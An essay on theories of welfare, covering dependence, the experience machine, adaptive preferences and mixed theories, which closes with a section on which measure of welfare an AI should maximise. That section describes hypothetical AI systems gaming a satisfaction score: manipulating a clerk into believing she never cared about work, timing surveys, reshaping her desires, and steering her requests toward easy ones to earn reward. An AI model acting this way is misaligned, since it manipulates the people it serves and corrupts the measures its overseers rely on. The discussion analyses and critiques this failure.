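Chan and colleagues report that women with jobs are more able to leave unhappy marriages. Women who are satisfied with their marriages are no more likely to divorce if they work, so a job seems to make leaving easier without making women want to leave. A dependent wife whose husband treats her well might report the same satisfaction as an employed one, and the difference between them would show only if he started treating her badly.

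Dependence can also make separation more costly. When Americans divorce after 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%. Chan and colleagues attribute the difference to years in which women gave up paid work to raise children, which lowers their earnings even if they have a job when the marriage ends. Some of the fall is unrelated to dependence, because two households cost more to run than one. Lower pay for women may also explain part of the gap between the sexes.

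Married men who depend entirely on their wives' income are more distressed than men who earn about as much as their wives. The norm that men should be breadwinners may explain this better than fear of losing support does.

Citizens of Gulf states have depended on their governments in a similar way. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier and more satisfied than private employees, which Chan and colleagues attribute to secure jobs, higher pay and lighter workloads. Many young people have preferred to wait unemployed for a government post than take a private job, which was sensible while the posts lasted. After oil prices crashed in 2014, governments tried to move citizens into private firms, but many held out for higher wages and some lacked the skills.

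Governments that cut subsidies on necessities often repressed the protests that followed. Chan and colleagues treat this as a danger of depending on the state. But these governments were authoritarian long before the cuts, so we can't tell how much dependence contributed. Citizens who can vote a government out have some power over the source of their income, even if they receive as much from it as citizens who can't.

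People can take state jobs without becoming less able to manage alone. The Civilian Conservation Corps employed young American men on environmental projects during the Great Depression. A study that Chan and colleagues cite found that taking part lengthened the men's lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6%. A randomised trial of Job Corps, a later version of the programme, had similar results. The Civilian Conservation Corps jobs were temporary, and the experience seems to have helped the men earn more after they left.

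### Satisfied and easier to harm

A person's satisfaction depends largely on how her life is going now, while her vulnerability depends on what would happen if something went wrong. Suppose the cousin rates his life 8 out of 10 in his brother's house and would rate it 7.5 if he supported himself. After ten years, there is a probability *q* that his brother throws him out, in which case he rates his life 3 for the following ten years, because he has no savings or recent work experience. Over the whole twenty years, his expected advantage from depending on his brother is

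5 + 5 × (1 − *q*) − 45 × *q* = 10 − 50*q* satisfaction-years.

He can expect to gain from the arrangement if the probability is below 20% and to lose if it is above 20%. But an interviewer who visits in the first ten years will record an 8 whether the probability is 1% or 60%.

The danger can also grow while his satisfaction stays the same. Each year without work makes it harder for him to find a job, so he would be worse off if he lost his brother's support. His brother may realise that he can't leave and start to make demands. The clerk is in a similar position if her support scheme pays her well and makes her decisions for her until she can no longer manage without it.

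Satisfaction surveys can pick up some of this, because people worry. Chan and colleagues report that employed people sometimes have lower well-being when unemployment rises around them, perhaps because they fear for their own jobs. But someone who trusts her provider, or doesn't think about the future, has no worry to report. To find out how exposed she is, an interviewer would have to ask who could stop her income, how long she could live without it and whether she could find other work.

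## Whether purpose and agency are good in themselves

Suppose the cousin's brother never throws him out. The cousin stays in the house until he dies, rates his life 8 out of 10 throughout, and never suffers the harm he was exposed to. We can still ask whether he was worse off than a man who felt exactly the same but supported himself. Anyone who answers yes thinks that agency is part of welfare and not just insurance. The argument for counting purpose and agency in this way has four steps:

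1. People can lose purpose or agency without a matching fall in their reported satisfaction or mood.
2. Such people are worse off, even if their experiences stay the same.
3. We can't explain this by treating purpose and agency only as means to other things.
4. So purpose and agency count towards welfare in their own right.

Hedonists reject step 2, because they think people with equally pleasant lives are equally well off. Desire theorists can accept it, but they explain the loss by pointing out that people want purpose and agency. If desire theorists are right, step 4 is true only of people who have those wants.

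### What the evidence can and can't support

The evidence for step 1 is fairly weak. Job loss is a poor example because satisfaction falls sharply, even though mood often holds steady. Among the refugees in Bangladesh, a satisfaction survey would have missed most of what work added, but a measure of mood would have shown it. Americans' sense of purpose fell slightly when they retired, while satisfaction stayed level in a different group, German retirees. Purpose also rose among Americans who retired because of pension rules. Dependence fits step 1 better, since the cousin can lose secure power without noticing. But none of the studies of dependence tracked the same people's agency, mood and satisfaction as they came to rely on someone else.

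Surveys also record only the *sense* of purpose. Suppose the man copying telephone directories was at first right that his work was worthwhile, because one town's directories existed nowhere else. If a library then found a full set and didn't tell him, he would lose a worthwhile aim but feel no different. Such cases show that step 1 can be true, which is all the philosophical argument needs, but they don't show how often it is true.

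Studies of health and length of life can't settle steps 2 and 3. Suppose two displaced men enjoy their days equally, but the one who finds purposeful work lives a year longer. Hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists can all count the extra year as a benefit without counting purpose itself. In step 2 we compare people whose experiences are the same, and someone who dies earlier has fewer. We therefore have to rely on judgements about imagined cases for both steps.

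### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined scientists who could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. You would choose two years of experiences from a large library, forget that you had done so, and come out briefly to choose the next two years. Other people could use the machines too, so nobody would need you outside. In a 1989 version, you enter for the rest of your life.

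Nozick thought we would refuse to plug into the experience machine, for three reasons. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. And we want contact with a reality that people did not make. He later added that someone on the machine makes no real choices, and we want to choose freely, not merely seem to.

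He also imagined two improvements, a "transformation machine" that would turn you into whatever sort of person you wanted to be and a "result machine" that would produce any result in the world that you would have produced. He thought these would still leave something out, and that the most disturbing thing about all the machines was "their living of our lives for us".

If Nozick is right, step 2 is true, since life on the machine could feel better than an ordinary life and still be worse. But people's refusal to plug in doesn't prove him right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that the argument works best as an inference to the best explanation: most people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that reality is good for them. Anyone with a better explanation for the refusals can therefore resist the conclusion.

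### Do people refuse for the right reasons?

*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students (84%) preferred reality when asked Nozick's original question. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that ignored the instructions, such as that the machine might break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people.

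People may also prefer to keep the life they have, a tendency psychologists call *status quo bias*. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports that 87% chose to stay when their real life would be in a maximum security prison, and half chose to stay when they would be a millionaire in Monaco. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still holds that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse Nozick's offer.

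These results weaken Nozick's argument less than they seem to. Each version had only 24 participants, and Rowland points out that reversing the question turns the bias in favour of the machine instead of removing it. Leaving the machine would also mean losing everyone you know, so some students may have chosen to stay out of attachment to people rather than to the status quo.

Weijers tried to reduce the bias in both directions by asking students to choose between a machine and reality for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in each. About 55% chose the machine. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, describes how hedonists use such findings to deny that most people share Nozick's intuition.

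But Boris's life in the machine was also vastly more enjoyable. Someone can think that reality is good in itself and still advise Boris to give it up for that much pleasure. Rowland therefore changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. In this version, 73 of 81 people said that he should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

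The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Rowland's study badly flawed because nobody could answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland anticipates this objection, pointing out that only one of the 73 participants said it made no difference, and that people who saw a tie should have split about evenly between the options. That defence is reasonable, but the study also faces the *freebie problem*. Someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters loses nothing by choosing reality, and gains something if she is wrong, so a near-convinced hedonist would give the same answer as Nozick. However, most participants explained their choice by saying that reality matters in itself, which is not how someone hedging would explain it.

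### Which loss do people mind?

Even if people have good reasons to refuse the machine, those reasons may have little to do with purpose or agency. The machine takes away real friends, knowledge, achievement and choice all at once. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) found that 42% of 140 Americans thought it best for themselves to enter a machine. When he told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68% thought so. Many people, then, seem to prefer reality mainly because other people are in it.

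Two versions of the Boris story come closer to testing agency. In 2011, Weijers told students that people in the experience machine still made autonomous decisions, and 75 of 124 (60%) chose the machine for Boris. The later version said that people in the machine only felt as if they made autonomous decisions, and 55% chose it. We might expect a larger fall if people cared a great deal about genuine choice, and a fall this small could easily be due to chance. But some students may not have noticed the change in wording.

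People who described their lives as purposeful were somewhat more inclined to stay out of the machine in both 2018 surveys. Those results narrowly missed statistical significance, and Weijers warns that he tested many possible predictors without correcting for the number of tests.

Another experiment suggests that people mind artificial happiness less than leaving the real world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by Hindriks and Douven in which 29% of participants said they would enter an experience machine, but 53% said they would take a pill that made them feel better without replacing their real friends and projects.

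To test purpose alone, we need a smaller change than moving into a tank. Suppose two clerks keep the books of two theatres and have the same experiences. One theatre uses its clerk's figures. At the other, a filing error sends the clerk's figures to a folder that nobody opens, and software produces the accounts. Nobody is deceiving her, both theatres get good accounts, and she will never find out. She still seems to suffer a real but modest loss, because she cares about her work making a difference and it doesn't.

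Agency is harder to isolate from other goods. In an example from Thomas Nagel that Heathwood discusses, a brain injury reduces an intelligent man to the mental condition of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies all his remaining desires. Nagel says most people would consider this a severe misfortune for the man himself, although he doesn't mind it. But the man has also lost his understanding and his adult friendships, so we can't attribute the whole misfortune to lost agency.

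The cousin has lost only secure power. If we stipulate that his brother will never interfere, many people will think the cousin has lost a safeguard he never needed. Step 2 is therefore more convincing for purpose and making one's own decisions than for freedom from other people's power.

### How hedonists reply

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that moral judgements distort our view of these cases. A real life contributes something to the world, so we think it morally better and then mistakenly conclude that it is better for the person living it. This probably does affect judgements about great novelists and scientists. The explanation is less plausible for the two clerks, because both theatres get their accounts done and nobody is worse served.

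Hedonists have another reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the strongest. They can admit that most people value real achievement for its own sake and explain why people would do so even if only pleasure mattered. People who believe that their work matters become absorbed in it and so enjoy themselves more. Because the belief is useful in this way, we might hold it whether or not it is true.

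This weakens the evidence for step 2 without refuting it. A similar explanation could undermine hedonism. Animals that liked food and disliked injury were more likely to survive, so we might believe that pleasure is good whether or not it is. Hedonists can answer that anyone in pain can tell directly that the pain is bad. But critics may reply that work nobody uses is almost as obviously pointless, once one knows that nobody uses it.

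Some hedonists change the theory instead. *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (Pallies 2025) describes a view of Fred Feldman's on which pleasure is the only good, but pleasure in something true is worth more than pleasure in something false. The clerk whose figures go astray is pleased that she is keeping the theatre solvent, but this is false, so her pleasure is worth less. Hedonists who take this view reach the verdict most people want, but they also concede step 2, because two people with identical experiences can then differ in welfare.

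Step 2 seems more likely true than false. The experiments have shown that Nozick's original story is less decisive than textbooks once claimed, but most people still prefer a real life to a simulated one that is no happier.

### Purpose and agency as things people want

A desire theorist can explain all this without a list of goods. The clerk wants the theatre to use her figures, and it doesn't, so her desire is unfulfilled even though she believes otherwise. Most people also want to run their own lives, so losing agency frustrates a desire in the same way.

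A desire theory fits the surveys in which Americans gave some weight to purpose and freedom when choosing between imagined lives. It also implies that the minority of people who would like to enter the experience machine would be better off inside it, an implication some people dislike.

Nozick rejected this explanation. He held that contact with reality is important whether or not we want it, and that we want it because it is important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Aristotle, similarly objects that people want to write a great novel because they think it would be a good thing to do, not the other way round. That sounds right for the clerk, who wants to help the theatre because she thinks it worth keeping open, but wrong for someone who likes coffee more than tea. Perhaps only some of the things that are good for us are good because we want them.

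### Wants that shrink to fit

A more practical objection is that people's wants depend on what they have had a chance to get. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the fable to describe people who, without realising why, stop wanting what they can't have. Philosophers call the resulting wants *adaptive preferences*. Elster distinguished this unconscious change from deliberately training oneself to want less, which can be an exercise of agency.

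The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been deprived for a long time, such as landless labourers and women dominated by their husbands, learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible. If we judge their welfare by pleasure or satisfied desires, we will underestimate how badly off they are. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum made the same argument about poor women in India. Both proposed judging welfare instead by what people are able to do and be. Nussbaum's list of these abilities includes planning one's own life and having some control over one's surroundings.

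Suppose a woman's husband has made all her decisions for thirty years, and she no longer wants a say. On a simple desire theory, she loses nothing by not having one, and she is better off than a wife in the same position who still objects.

A desire theorist can reply that her other wants have probably not shrunk as much. She may still want to rest, to see her sister and to keep some of the money she earns, and a theory that counts all her desires will include these frustrated ones. This reply has force because people seldom stop wanting everything that a lack of power denies them. But it treats her lack of a say as bad only because of what else she misses. If her husband grants every one of those wishes, the theory implies that she lacks nothing.

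Distrusting every want that has changed to fit circumstances would also be a mistake. The unemployed Germans who retired and stopped expecting to find a job may have sensibly accepted their situation. A thirty-year-old who gives up hope of becoming a professional footballer is probably better off for it. We can't tell from how a want arose whether satisfying it is good for the person. Most of us acquired our taste for our local food without reflecting on it, yet satisfying that taste can still be good for us.

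### The pill that replaces desires

The philosopher Richard Arneson raised the opposite problem, in which someone's desires become easier to satisfy. In his example, a man is married to Sam, devoted to his family and friends, and keen on philosophy and mountain biking. He can take a pill that would make all these desires disappear and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. Since these are easy to get, he would satisfy more desires over his lifetime. If welfare is the total of satisfied desires, he should take the pill.

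An objective-list theorist can say that his new life would be worse because his new pursuits are worth less. But *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* changes the example so that the pill leaves him wanting only to learn about the world. He would be happier, have no false beliefs about his life and spend it on something worthwhile. The essay still concludes that taking the pill could be worse for him if he prefers to honour his present attachments. A theorist whose list gives great weight to knowledge would have trouble explaining why, unless the list also gives enough weight to love or agency.

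The essay proposes that we should satisfy people's existing preferences but not count creating and satisfying new ones as a benefit. For example, suppose Arneson's present desires would give him 70 units of satisfaction over his life if he keeps them and none if he takes the pill, while the new desires would give him 90.

| | Without the pill | With the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Counting all satisfied desires | 70 | 90 |
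| Counting only desires he has before deciding | 70 | 0 |

The second method gives the answer most people want. But under it, parents get no credit for awakening a child's love of music, and if someone helped the dominated wife to want a say and then get one, satisfying her new desire would not count as a benefit.

Another reply is to judge a person's good from her present point of view. *Change Your Desires to Fit the World or Change the World* discusses Faith, a pilot who can become an astronaut or take a pill that makes her content to remain a pilot. The two options are equal if we compare only her later satisfaction. But on one view, her good is what she would want now if she foresaw all the consequences, which is presumably to become an astronaut.

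These replies rely on the desires people already have, but adaptive preferences are a problem because we have reason to distrust those desires. A theory that handles both cases needs a way to tell which existing desires to trust.

### Would better information help?

Desire theorists usually answer by appealing to what a person would want if they were better informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk from early childhood. He could leave the monastery to become a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no idea what either life is like. If he knew, he might choose to be a gardener. The wife may likewise want a say once she remembers what it is like to have one.

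This works when the problem is ignorance, but people can know exactly what they are missing and remain resigned to it. The encyclopedia also includes John Rawls's example of someone who wants above all to count blades of grass, in its version a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options. Full information doesn't guarantee that she will want anything better, or that the wife will want a say.

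Heathwood points out that what she would want if fully informed may also bore or even repel her as she is now. It is then hard to see how getting it would benefit her. And as we saw earlier, the theorist can't stipulate that an informed person would want agency. So desire theorists can justify counting purpose and agency for the many people who want them, but can't explain why someone who is well informed and sincerely doesn't want them would be missing anything.

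### Goods that leave a person cold

An objective-list theorist can explain that easily, but faces the reverse difficulty. Heathwood's example is Henry, who reads that knowledge is one of the basic goods of life and so learns a great deal about insects. He doesn't enjoy this knowledge, care about it or use it, and he never will. It is hard to believe that it has made his life better. Heathwood also imagines someone who moves to a state with fewer laws, gets nothing else she wants from the move and finds that she doesn't care about being freer.

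Philosophers call this the *alienation objection*. It is perhaps the main reason to prefer theories on which a person's good depends on her own attitudes. Peter Railton called it "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that her good might fail to engage her in any way, even if she were rational and aware.

Alwood (2023) replies in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being* that every theory allows some alienation. In one example, John believes that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. When one of his ordinary desires is satisfied, he sincerely denies that he has benefited, but a desire theorist has to say that he has. So even on a desire theory, someone can fail to recognise his own good.

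Alwood is right about that, but John at least wanted what he got, whereas Henry has no positive attitude to his knowledge at all. Alwood accepts that a stronger version of the objection, which excludes only goods from which a person is *completely* alienated, is plausible. He argues that hedonists can accept it too, because people can hardly be completely indifferent to pleasure. This is little help to someone who wants to count agency as a good in itself, because people can be completely indifferent to agency.

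The alienation objection gives us more reason to doubt that agency is good for everyone than to doubt that purpose is. Having a purpose involves pursuing an aim, and people who pursue an aim for its own sake already care about it to some extent. If the clerk felt nothing about the theatre and worked there only for the wage, we would not say that the theatre gave her a purpose. But she can have options and make her own decisions while wishing that someone else would make them.

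### Who writes the list, and what each item weighs

Putting purpose and agency on a list of goods also raises the question of who decides what belongs on it. Philosophers write most of these lists, and they may well overrate knowledge and reflection. They also don't seem to be especially good judges of imagined cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by Guido Löhr in which philosophers' answers to different versions of the experience machine were only slightly more consistent than other people's. Among those who preferred reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of others misread the scenario or added things to it.

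Critics also call such lists elitist, since they can imply that something is good for people who neither want nor enjoy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a theory can be both elitist and true. Including agency on the list also counts against coercion, because forcing people to pursue the other goods would deprive them of agency. Anyone can propose a correction to the list by describing two lives that differ in one respect, as with the two clerks, and asking which is better.

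Weighing the items is harder. Suppose we score the clerk's two possible arrangements from 0 to 10 for enjoyment and for agency, and let

welfare = enjoyment + *w* × agency,

where *w* is the weight of agency relative to enjoyment. The outings score 8 for enjoyment and 3 for agency, and the theatre job scores 7 and 6. The theatre job is better if 7 + 6*w* is greater than 8 + 3*w*, which means that *w* must be more than one third. Two people can agree that agency is good in itself and still recommend different arrangements because one sets *w* at 0.2 and the other at 0.5.

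We have no accepted way to find *w*. T. M. Scanlon doubts that a general theory could tell us how to compare such goods, because so much depends on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people make these comparisons all the time, for instance when they consider a well-paid job far from their friends. Such choices show that rough comparisons are possible, but not that one weight is right for everybody. De Brigard's results suggest at least that the weight of reality is limited, since nearly all his students preferred a pleasant illusion to a real prison. Hedonists avoid comparing different kinds of goods, but they still have to compare very different pleasures and pains.

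### Requiring both value and endorsement

*Mixed theories*, also called hybrid theories, combine the two approaches. Heathwood describes them as holding that a life goes well when a person gets things that have some value of their own and that she also wants or likes. On this view, Henry gains nothing from his knowledge of insects because he doesn't care about it, and the grass-counter gains nothing from counting because it isn't worthwhile, however much she wants to do it.

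A mixed theory also handles adaptive preferences better than one might expect. The wife who no longer wants a say would gain nothing from getting one while she remains indifferent. But she is worse off than if she had kept both her say and her wish for it, because she would then have had something worthwhile that she valued. A desire theorist can't easily say this, because on that theory losing her say doesn't make her worse off once she no longer wants it.

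But the strict version is too restrictive. If someone enjoys counting blades of grass, her enjoyment surely does her some good. Most people would do better to accept a looser version, in which pleasure is good in itself and worthwhile things that a person cares about are an additional good.

The altered version of Arneson's pill remains a problem for a mixed theory. After taking it, he would pursue something worthwhile and care about it, which seems to meet both conditions. A mixed theorist could require that people come to care about things through their own reflection and experience rather than manipulation. This is close to L. W. Sumner's requirement that satisfaction be authentic, and it gives agency a second role, since agency would help determine which other things count. But upbringing, advertising and advice all influence what people care about, and it is difficult to distinguish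 these influences from manipulation.

Pallies ties a person's good to her attitudes in a different way. On his view, something is good for a person if she is disposed to take pleasure in it, and bad for her if she is disposed to take displeasure in it. The thing itself is good for her, not only the pleasure. He leaves open whether other things are good regardless of her attitudes. His view may help with adaptive preferences, because the wife might take great pleasure in having a say even though she has stopped wanting one.

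He also separates gains from losses. He describes one violinist who would be thrilled to have the audience's attention but doesn't mind being ignored, and another who takes attention for granted and hates being ignored. People may differ in the same way about agency. The clerk might delight in running her own life without having suffered when others ran it, while a colleague might hardly notice his independence until he loses it.

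If some mixed theory is right, the four-step argument succeeds in a limited form. Purpose and agency are good in themselves for people who care about them, and people who stop caring may have lost something. But more choices don't in themselves improve the life of someone who is, and will remain, indifferent to having them.

### Four people

To compare the theories, take four people and set aside any difference in how long they live.

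- The displaced worker has lost a job he valued. His days are about as pleasant as before, but he is much less satisfied and wants to work.
- The lottery winner has kept a job she likes. She is slightly more satisfied and feels much the same from day to day.
- The contented retiree used to care about her work. She no longer wants it, has no other aims and enjoys her days as much as ever.
- The contented dependant lives pleasantly on someone else's money, lets that person make his decisions and wants nothing else.

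The objective list in the table includes purpose and agency. The mixed theory is the looser version, which also counts pleasure.

| | Hedonism | Desire-satisfaction theory | Objective-list theory | Mixed theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced worker | About as well off as before | Worse off, because he wants work and has none | Worse off, unless he finds other worthwhile aims | Worse off, because he has lost something worthwhile that he cares about |
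| Lottery winner | About as well off as before | Better off if the money gets her more of what she wants | Slightly better off, because she has more options | Better off if she cares about her new options |
| Contented retiree | As well off as before | About as well off as before, unless her earlier wish to work still counts | Worse off for lack of aims, though control over her time may make up for it | Worse off than when she had work she cared about; new aims would help only if she came to care about them |
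| Contented dependant | As well off as an independent person who feels the same | Well off, because he has what he wants | Worse off than an independent person who feels the same | Worse off than someone who runs his own life and values doing so; independence would not in itself help him while he remains indifferent to it |

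## Which measure of welfare an AI should aim at

Even if philosophers agreed that the mixed theory is right about all four of these people, developers could do harm by building an AI system to maximise welfare on that theory, because no system can observe welfare directly. It can only maximise a recorded measure, such as survey answers, choices or ratings, and every such measure differs from welfare in some cases. The best target may therefore be a poor account of what is good for people, provided that a system can maximise it without doing much damage.

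### What happens when a system maximises a measure

Suppose the AI system running the payroll clerk's support scheme aims to raise her reported life satisfaction. Here are four things it could do, with invented effects in points.

| Action | Effect on her answer | Effect on her welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol her on a good course | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Help her get the theatre job she wants | +1.5 | +2.0 |
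| Time the survey to follow a pleasant outing | +1.8 | 0 |
| Persuade her over several months that she never cared about work | +3.0 | −1.0 |

A system that can think only of the course and the theatre job picks the job, which is also best for her, so at this stage satisfaction looks like an excellent target. A more capable system thinks of all four options and picks persuasion, even though the survey question hasn't changed. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it.

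Random errors matter too, though they do less harm. If real gains and measurement errors are unrelated and each follow a bell curve around zero, then

expected real gain = measured gain × V ÷ (V + E),

where V is the variance of the real gains among the available actions and E is the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, an action that scores 3 brings a real gain of 1.5 on average. That is disappointing, but still a gain. The serious harm comes from actions with enormous errors, such as manipulation, and a system that can search more actions is more likely to find one.

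Developers could tell the system to maximise less hard. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, have their system choose each action with a probability proportional to

2^(β × score),

where a larger β means harder maximising. With a β of 1, an action that scores one point higher is twice as likely; with a β of 10, it is 1,024 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham want a moderate value because their own measure almost certainly misses something important. But moderation only goes so far. With a β of 1, the clerk's system would still choose the persuasion about 49% of the time, so its developers would also have to rule out manipulation in some other way.

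Delay also widens the gap between users' approval and their well-being. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that less regret or steady progress towards a goal may show up only weeks after a conversation. Developers therefore tend to reward quick signals such as approval, and a system gets very good at producing them.

### Three ways to raise a satisfaction score

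A system can raise the clerk's score without improving her circumstances by changing her answer, her standard or her as a person.

The AI could change her *answer* by having the interviewer call on the day her daughter graduates, or by teaching her that most people in her position call their lives an 8. This is not a benefit under any theory of welfare. It could change her *standard* by repeatedly telling her about former colleagues who are doing worse. Every story might be true, and she would really be better off under the life satisfaction theory. It could change the *person* by gradually giving her a taste for things that are easy to supply, a slow version of Arneson's pill. A desire theorist who counts new desires would have to call that an improvement.

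If the target is the average score of everyone in the scheme, the system could also find reasons to remove the unhappiest people.

Forbidding all changes to the standards people judge themselves by would be a mistake. A good counsellor may help someone stop comparing herself with a richer sister, and unemployed Germans seem to have gained when retirement relaxed the standard they judged themselves by. Unlike someone being manipulated, the counsellor's client knows what the counsellor is doing and can refuse, but a satisfaction score doesn't record either fact. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about AI assistants. A satisfied user may have got what she wanted, or the assistant may have subtly influenced what she wanted, and the two can look the same.

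### Giving people what they prefer

An AI could instead aim to satisfy people's preferences, either *stated* ones, which people report, or *revealed* ones, which researchers infer from choices. This respects people's own priorities better than aiming at a satisfaction score out of 10. If the clerk would accept less satisfaction for the sake of her children, an AI with this aim can help her act on that preference.

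In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe satisfying people's preferences as the dominant approach in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act according to people's values) and argue against it. They hold that preferences come from people's values and reasons and shift with context. Edelman and colleagues add that choices reflect a mix of values, addictions and social pressure. For example, a woman who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or afraid of her father's disapproval.

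Inferring preferences from choices also requires an assumption about how well people choose. Suppose the clerk takes the bus that goes to the theatre. She might want to go there and have picked the right bus, or she might want to avoid the theatre and always pick the wrong bus. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations is not enough to rule out such absurd possibilities. In practice everyone assumes that people are roughly competent, which is more sensible when they are choosing a bus than when they are gambling.

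A system rewarded for satisfying preferences may also get more reward by changing what people ask for. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for each request it fulfils, and it fulfils 95% of the clerk's requests for a film to watch but only 40% of her requests for help finding work. Over 100 requests, its expected reward is 95 if she asks only about films and 40 if she asks only about jobs, so steering her towards films increases its reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that prefer better results for whatever the user asks but have no preference between one series of requests and another. Such a system would try hard to find her a job and would have no incentive to steer her towards films. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this property into systems at scale.

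### Giving people what they would prefer if informed

An AI that aimed at *informed* preferences could handle cases in which the clerk doesn't know that the theatre is about to close, often by simply telling her. But if it acts on a prediction of what she would want if she knew more, nobody can check the prediction by asking her, because she doesn't yet have that knowledge. If outings are easier to arrange than jobs, the system could meet its target by predicting that she would come to prefer outings.

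Someone also has to decide what "informed" means. Edelman and colleagues point out that economists who try to "launder" errors out of people's preferences must bring in outside judgements about which information matters and which conditions distort a choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people's values can change without their learning anything. If the clerk takes up religion at fifty, her old and new values may be equally well informed, and then the target doesn't determine which the AI should serve.

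Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version for all of humanity in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition, in which a superintelligent AI would do what people would want if they were wiser and had thought longer. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, prefer more immediate goals, partly because they don't assume people's ideas of a good life would converge.

### Adding purpose and agency to an index

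Laukkonen and colleagues want AI systems to actively support flourishing as well as avoid harm. They warn that a system trained on a single stand-in for well-being, such as happiness or productivity, may distort the lives it is meant to improve, since good lives can include struggle and moral conflict. They want systems that can represent several conceptions of a good life and let users and communities choose which to pursue.

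One way to do this is an index that adds purpose and agency to satisfaction. It would give the clerk's system a reason to choose the theatre job over the persuasion, since the job would score well on both purpose and agency. But the system could also exploit the new measures. It could raise her reported purpose by praising trivial work, or raise her count of options by offering forty almost identical courses. With several measures to choose from, a strong system would raise whichever was easiest.

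Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which record why people value something as well as what they choose. In one method, an interviewer asks people what they pay attention to in important choices, then leaves out anything that matters only as a means, such as acquiring wealth. Someone asking for health advice might turn out to care more about vitality and joy than about living as long as possible. Such an interview could reveal what purpose means to the clerk before anyone tries to measure it. Edelman and colleagues describe these models as still mostly theoretical.

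### Counting purpose twice

Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that the goods in different theories feed one another: virtues help people achieve meaningful goals, which makes them satisfied and happy. If so, an index that adds these goods together may count some of them twice. Let S be satisfaction, P purpose and *a* the weight that developers give to purpose:

W = S + *a*P.

Suppose satisfaction already rises by *c* points for each point of purpose, so that S = M + *c*P, where M is everything else that contributes to satisfaction. Then

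W = M + (*a* + *c*)P.

If purpose already has a weight of *c*, adding a weight of *a* brings its total to *a* + *c*. Developers who want the total to be *w* should therefore add only *w* − *c*.

The mistake can change a decision. In this invented example, *c* is 0.3 and the developers want a total weight of 0.5.

| | Outings | Theatre job |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else (M) | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| Purpose (P) | 3 | 7 |
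| Satisfaction (M + 0.3P) | 7.4 | 6.1 |
| Correct index (S + 0.2P) | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Index that counts purpose twice (S + 0.5P) | 8.9 | 9.6 |

The outings are better on the developers' own view of how much purpose matters, but the careless index favours the job.

An index can sometimes include both purpose and satisfaction without double counting. If S measures only enjoyment, and purpose is good in itself and also makes work more enjoyable, then purpose contributes two different goods and the index should count both. Double counting occurs when S is the clerk's judgment of her whole life and she has already considered how much purpose matters to her. Life satisfaction is closer to such a judgment than to enjoyment, so developers who add purpose to it should give purpose a smaller weight than they would alongside a measure of enjoyment.

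The developers would have trouble estimating *c*. Cheerful people tend to rate both their purpose and their satisfaction highly, so a simple comparison between people would exaggerate how much purpose adds to satisfaction. The developers would then give purpose too little extra weight. Experiments that raise purpose in randomly chosen people would help, but *c* probably also varies from person to person.

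### Protecting the power to choose

An AI could leave the weighing to the clerk and aim only to preserve her ability to choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come close to this when they suggest aligning AI assistants with the ideal of a good assistant instead of with preferences. A good assistant helps the person make an informed choice between two hard options without pretending to know which is better. It also lets her values develop without manipulating them, and may refuse to help her harm others.

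To turn this into a target, developers need a measure of the power to choose. Researchers have developed one called *empowerment*, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define as

𝔈 = max I(A; S′), taken over all p(a).

A is the person's action, and S′ is what she observes afterwards. The mutual information, I(A; S′), measures in bits how much learning her action would reduce an observer's uncertainty about S′. It depends on p(a), how often she takes each action. Empowerment is the largest value I(A; S′) can reach across all possible mixes of actions, so it measures the influence she could have, whatever she actually does.

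If every action has one certain result, the formula reduces to

𝔈 = log₂(number of different results she can bring about).

A person who can bring about any one of eight results has 3 bits of empowerment, and a person whose actions can lead to only one result has none. Two doors into the same room count as one option because they lead to the same result. If officials assign jobs by lottery regardless of what an applicant writes on a form, filling it in gives her no empowerment.

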